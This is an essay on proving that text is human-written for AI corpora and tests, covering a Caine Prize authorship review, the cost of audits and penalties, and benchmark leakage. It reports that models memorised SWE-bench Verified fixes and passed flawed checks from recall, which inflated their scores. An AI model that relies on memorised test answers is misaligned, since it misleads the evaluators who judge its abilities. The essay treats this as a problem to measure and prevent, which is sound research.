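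The prize's organisers opened a review on October 11 and upheld the award a month later. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, they interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent investigator examined the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The author and publisher also supplied documents showing how the story developed. The organisers found no evidence of AI use and said that detectors alone are not a reliable way to determine authorship.

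Kundizeza had therefore kept more records than many writers do, and they support his account. But drafts and editing times cannot show where each sentence came from, since someone could spend 27 hours revising generated text. Pangram's score cannot settle the matter either. The detector has very few false positives on average, but as Visokay and colleagues note, detectors' errors depend on the kind of text. The organisers could reasonably uphold the award because an accusation needs proof. A corpus curator can be stricter and leave out an uncertain text, since doing so need not accuse anyone.

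Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026) reports that publishers must submit an AI declaration with every story entered for the 2027 prize, and shortlisted writers must make their own. The rules exclude AI translations and AI-generated text, even if a person has rewritten it, but allow spelling and grammar tools. The organisers must get a writer's consent before running an AI detector. The rules help honest entrants by making clear what counts as cheating, but they do not require anyone to keep a record of the writing.

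### How large a penalty has to be

Contracts can back up declarations with audits and penalties. Suppose a curator audits a share a of texts, and an audit exposes cheating with probability q. A cheat who escapes gains g, mostly in saved time. A cheat whom the audit exposes loses that gain and pays a penalty L. The chance of exposure is aq, so cheating does not pay on average if

(1 − aq)g − aqL < 0,

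which gives

L > g(1 − aq)/(aq).

If the curator audits 5 percent of texts and catches 60 percent of the cheating among them, aq is 0.03. The penalty must then be more than 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times the gain from cheating. If a chatbot saves a writer $60 worth of work on a $75 article, the penalty has to exceed about $1,940, which is roughly the pay for 26 articles.

| Share of texts audited | Penalty needed if audits catch 60% of cheating | Penalty needed if audits catch 90% |
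|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 times the gain | 21 times |
| 20% | 7.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 100% | 0.7 times | 0.1 times |

Few freelancers would sign a contract with a $1,940 fine, and a curator would struggle to collect one from a writer abroad. Losing future work is a more practical penalty. A regular contributor who expects to earn several thousand dollars more from the project has a good reason to be honest, while someone who plans to submit one text does not. A curator could also hold back part of each payment until the end of the contract.

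Repeated cheating is easier to catch. If an audit has a 3 percent chance of exposing each dishonest text, a writer who cheats on 50 texts has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.97^50) of being caught at least once. The curator could then remove all of that writer's texts, much as Wikipedia's editors do under presumptive removal. A personhood credential would stop the writer from returning under another name.

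Heavy penalties also make mistakes more serious. If audits wrongly condemn 1 percent of the honest texts they examine, and the curator audits 5 percent, a writer who submits 500 honest texts has about a 22 percent chance of at least one wrong finding. Davalos and Zhang propose rules for schools that would suit a corpus too. Schools would measure error rates for different groups before using the system, tell writers in advance what the software records, show them the same timeline the reviewer sees, and treat a flag as a reason to talk with the writer.

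An audit could combine the log, the writer's notes and an interview about particular choices in the text. If an editor paid $40 an hour spent an hour on each audit, auditing 5 percent of articles that cost $75 each would add an average of $2 per article, or less than 3 percent. Auditing every article would raise the cost by more than half. The 60 percent detection rate is an assumption, so a curator should test it by secretly including some generated texts.

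Supervised writing can give stronger evidence. Writers could work in a room on computers without internet access, hand in their phones and receive the topic when they arrive. If 20 people each wrote 500 words in a two-hour session, and the room and supervisor cost $150, supervision would add 1.5 cents a word, which is small compared with a fee of 10 cents a word. But a million tokens would take 75 sessions, and a billion would take 75,000. Supervision also suits short essays and stories better than reporting or long books, which need research and weeks of work.

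### Who would be left out

Requiring strict proof excludes some people who write their own words. Condrey lists several groups whose typing could mislead a classifier, including people with motor impairments, slow typists, second-language writers, and blind people who use screen readers. People who dictate produce no keystrokes while they compose. Phone keyboards and non-Latin scripts also need separate tests, especially for languages with little text online, because many of their speakers may write mainly on phones. Davalos and Zhang add that dictating a text, or writing it in another program and pasting it in, can look like pasting from a chatbot.

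A curator can accept other evidence from these writers, such as an audio recording of dictation or a supervised session with the writer's usual equipment. This costs more per text, but a corpus that excluded these writers would be less representative of human writing.

People who need AI for the wording itself are harder to include. When Stanford Graduate School of Business researchers surveyed Prolific participants, about a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions, and the most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes people who use a model for translation or wording from those who let it do the whole task. People in the first group may have original ideas, but their finished text is still AI-edited or synthetic.

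Such writers could submit what they wrote before the model changed it. A dyslexic writer's misspelled draft or a story in Shona is human-written, and either may be more useful to a corpus than a polished English version. Readers and prize juries usually want the polished version, so the curator would have to ask for the draft and tell writers that mistakes won't count against them.

Anonymous writers, such as whistleblowers and dissidents, may not want any institution to hold their name, iris data or typing rhythm. Personhood credentials are supposed to protect them from the websites they use, but they still have to trust the issuer, and their writing style may identify them anyway. A curator could put anonymous texts in a separate part of the corpus, labelled with whatever weaker evidence exists, so that developers can decide whether to use them.

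## Human text for testing models

A test needs so little text that a curator can afford strict proof of authorship for all of it. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 questions and about 1.8 points with 2,000. A test of 2,000 items, each a 300-word passage, would contain 600,000 words, or 800,000 tokens. At the rates used in "Proving that a person wrote the signed text", 10 cents a word for the writers and 1.5 cents for supervision, it would cost $69,000 and take 60 sessions.

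Tests are easier to spoil than training corpora. A small share of the wrong text can bias a result, and once someone publishes a test, later models may train on it. Leaked test items make a model look more capable than it is. If machine text gets into reference text that is supposed to be human, the model's writing usually looks more human than it is.

### Test items that leak into training

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024, is a well-documented case of leakage. It has 500 tasks, each based on a bug report from one of 12 public software projects. The model has to change the code to pass hidden checks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers reviewed the tasks, with three reviewing each one.

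OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

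Memory was especially useful because many of the hidden checks were unfair. In one task, the checks required a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Those 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the whole test, well above the 5 to 10 percent error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

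By September 1, 2026 the best score was 97 percent, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. Newer models may be better at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too harsh. It is at least as likely that the models memorised the fixes. Even a modest leak can raise a score noticeably. A model that can solve 60 percent of the tasks, and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of the full set, will score 68 percent.

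OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The main problems this time were bad instructions and bad checks. Proof of human authorship would not have prevented these problems or the leaks from the first test.

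### Machine text in the human reference

Some tests compare a model's writing with a sample of human writing, called the reference. A researcher might measure vocabulary or sentence length, or count false alarms from a detector, as Visokay and colleagues did with web pages from before 2022. Let H be the average of some measure in human text and M its average in the model's text. If a share c of the reference secretly comes from the same model, the reference average is

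R = (1 − c)H + cM,

and the measured gap is

M − R = (1 − c)(M − H).

When c is 24 percent, roughly the share of web pages with AI text in August 2026, the measured gap is 76 percent of the true one. Collecting more equally impure text won't correct this underestimate.

The error in ratios can be much larger. If the model uses a word 27 times as often as people do, the measured ratio against this reference is only 27 / (0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 27), or about 3.7.

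Refreshing a reference every year can also create a false appearance of progress. If its machine-written share rises from 5 to 24 percent, the measured gap between the model and people shrinks by a fifth even if neither has changed. A researcher who knows the machine-written share, c, can correct the result by dividing it by 1 − c, but this assumes that the machine-written text resembles the output of the model under test. If that text came from an older model that differed from people twice as much on the same measure, a 24 percent share would make the measured gap 48 percent smaller than the true gap, instead of 24 percent smaller.

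Filtering with a good detector could reduce c to a percent or two, which is small enough for many purposes. However, the detector's false alarms remove the human texts that look most like machine text. This leaves a reference that is less machine-like than human writing as a whole, so the measured gap between human and machine text may be too large. For studies of style, a reference that relies on dates or supervision is safer.

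### Unfamiliar text and proven text

Text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human-written, but it was probably in current models' training data. Text from last week is too recent to have been included, but a human may not have written it. Each way of building a test handles this tradeoff differently.

Dated snapshots are the cheapest source of human reference text. For example, the old *PNAS* abstracts mentioned in "Archives from before November 2022" cost almost nothing to collect. They are fine for measuring how scientists used to write, but they are a poor test of whether a model can answer questions about the papers.

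Testers can instead collect newly written items and record their dates. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024 with about 400 problems from programming contests, lets a tester choose only problems that appeared after a model's training data ended. Testers need new problems for each generation of models, and a new problem may closely resemble an old one. A chatbot's help with wording matters little if a programming problem is new and correct, but the same help would make a text useless as a reference for human style.

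Private test sets slow down leakage. For GDPval, a test of professional work with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI had specialists write the tasks privately and had trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but gives no cost. It has published 220 of the tasks. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, according to the software company Tessl, so 1,134 are outside the public part.

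Keeping a test secret makes its errors harder to find, because outsiders can't audit it. The test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company. For tests that have to circulate, OpenAI recommends passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a unique line of characters that the tester puts in every file, so that developers can search their training data for it and delete the files. This works only if developers search, and it misses copies without the line.

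Text written under supervision can be both new and demonstrably human. Examination boards already collect such text. One public research set has 1,244 scripts by people who sat a Cambridge English exam in 2000 and 2001, and a new set could use the same arrangement. This method would suit the 2,000 passages costed above, but they would all come from people willing to write under supervision.

The curator would also have to ration the passages. Using 200 a year would make the set last ten years, but an 80 percent score on 200 questions is uncertain by 5.5 points either way, so the test could detect a large difference between models but not a small one.

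### Models that have read only old text

A tester can also resolve the conflict by limiting the model's training data. If a model has trained only on text from before 1931, testers can use text written between 1931 and 2022, because it is new to the model and its dates still show that people wrote it.

Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge is not good enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which such an instruction left a 52 percent gap between simulated and true ignorance. Economists have the same problem when they test whether a model can forecast prices it may already have read about. Some therefore use ChronoGPT, a series of models with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

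Talkie was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of mainly English text from before 1931. The researchers also tested whether their models could write Python, a programming language from 1991. After seeing a few examples, the models could sometimes write a correct new program, which leaked answers are unlikely to explain. The successes were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

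Old text has its own problems, including transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is another reason to use human proofreaders.

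Other languages have less material. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of pre-1918 Polish text with 3.1 billion words, or about 4 billion tokens at the usual conversion rate for English.

### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie's training text was meant to exclude modern documents, and a filter removed those with suspicious vocabulary, but the model can still describe some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Wrong dates in library catalogues let some modern documents through, and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes.

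*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two such leaks in its model, TypewriterLM, to an error in using catalogue dates. The catalogue date for a journal or other long-running series may be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* started in 1789, so a later volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 passed the filter. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain that act.

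Builders look for leaks in several ways. The corpus for GPT-1900, a model limited to text from before 1900, excludes any document with words such as "photon" or "transistor", and any with five or more references to later years. After training, a builder can measure how much a description of an event surprises the model. The usual unit is bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes.

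Luo and colleagues applied this to 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cut-off and 1.60 for later ones. A rise like this shows that most of the later text is missing from the training data, but a few leaked documents would hardly change the average.

They therefore also asked several models what they knew about 1,744 of the events. The table shows the share of those events for which a model gave correct details that were not in the question.

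| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events before the cut-off | Events after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect result means very little, because the model has almost no knowledge of its own period either. Dividing the last column by the one before it roughly adjusts for differences in ability, and gives 1.7 percent for talkie and 3 percent for TypewriterLM. These figures come from only about nine and seven events respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. A few answers may also be lucky guesses.

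Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach the finished model to hold a conversation. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the cut-off date to this stage as well as to pretraining. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a fairly lenient method that uses a modern model to remove examples containing time-sensitive facts. Luo and colleagues required every answer to use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the". Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude as a judge, and after that training an earlier version of talkie answered in lists, like a modern web article.

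### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would consider a model that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

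A single later document in the corpus could make a success inconclusive. *Annalen der Physik*, the German journal that published Einstein's full account of general relativity in 1916, began in 1799. If a catalogue dated the whole series by its first year, the paper would enter the corpus, and a model that produced the right equations might be reproducing them from its training data. Models often don't retain text that appears only once in training, but the tester could not rule out memorization. A failure would be easier to interpret, since a leak could only have helped the model.

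Keeping out every misdated document is difficult. If a corpus has 500,000 volumes and one in 100,000 has a badly wrong date, it will contain five such volumes on average, and the chance that it contains none is under 1 percent. Most of these volumes would have nothing to do with gravity. If the model succeeded, the builders could search the corpus for the theory's equations and vocabulary, remove anything doubtful, and train the model again. They could also ask the model about the sinking of the Titanic in 1912, but a model that fails to answer could still have been trained on a physics paper from 1916.

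Strict word filters can also damage the experiment. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time in a single geometry by 1908, so a filter that rejected every text about "spacetime" might remove ideas that Einstein needed.

The tester's questions are another source of hints. Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper, reports that Michael Hla, who trained GPT-1900, gave a model limited to pre-1900 text Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. Einstein had that idea in 1907, after the model's cutoff, and it was an important step towards general relativity. The model mostly failed at this and other problems in modern physics, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. A reader who knows the right answer can easily pick out one promising sentence from many poor ones, so the tester should set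 the scoring rules before the test.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models could deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions. Models' failures so far are weak evidence for this, because the models are small and were trained on limited text. One of these models, talkie, scores 49.8 percent on a test of everyday reasoning, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters.

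A fairer attempt needs a larger model, and so more old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text. The builders would also have to add a lot of German text, because Einstein and many other physicists published in German.
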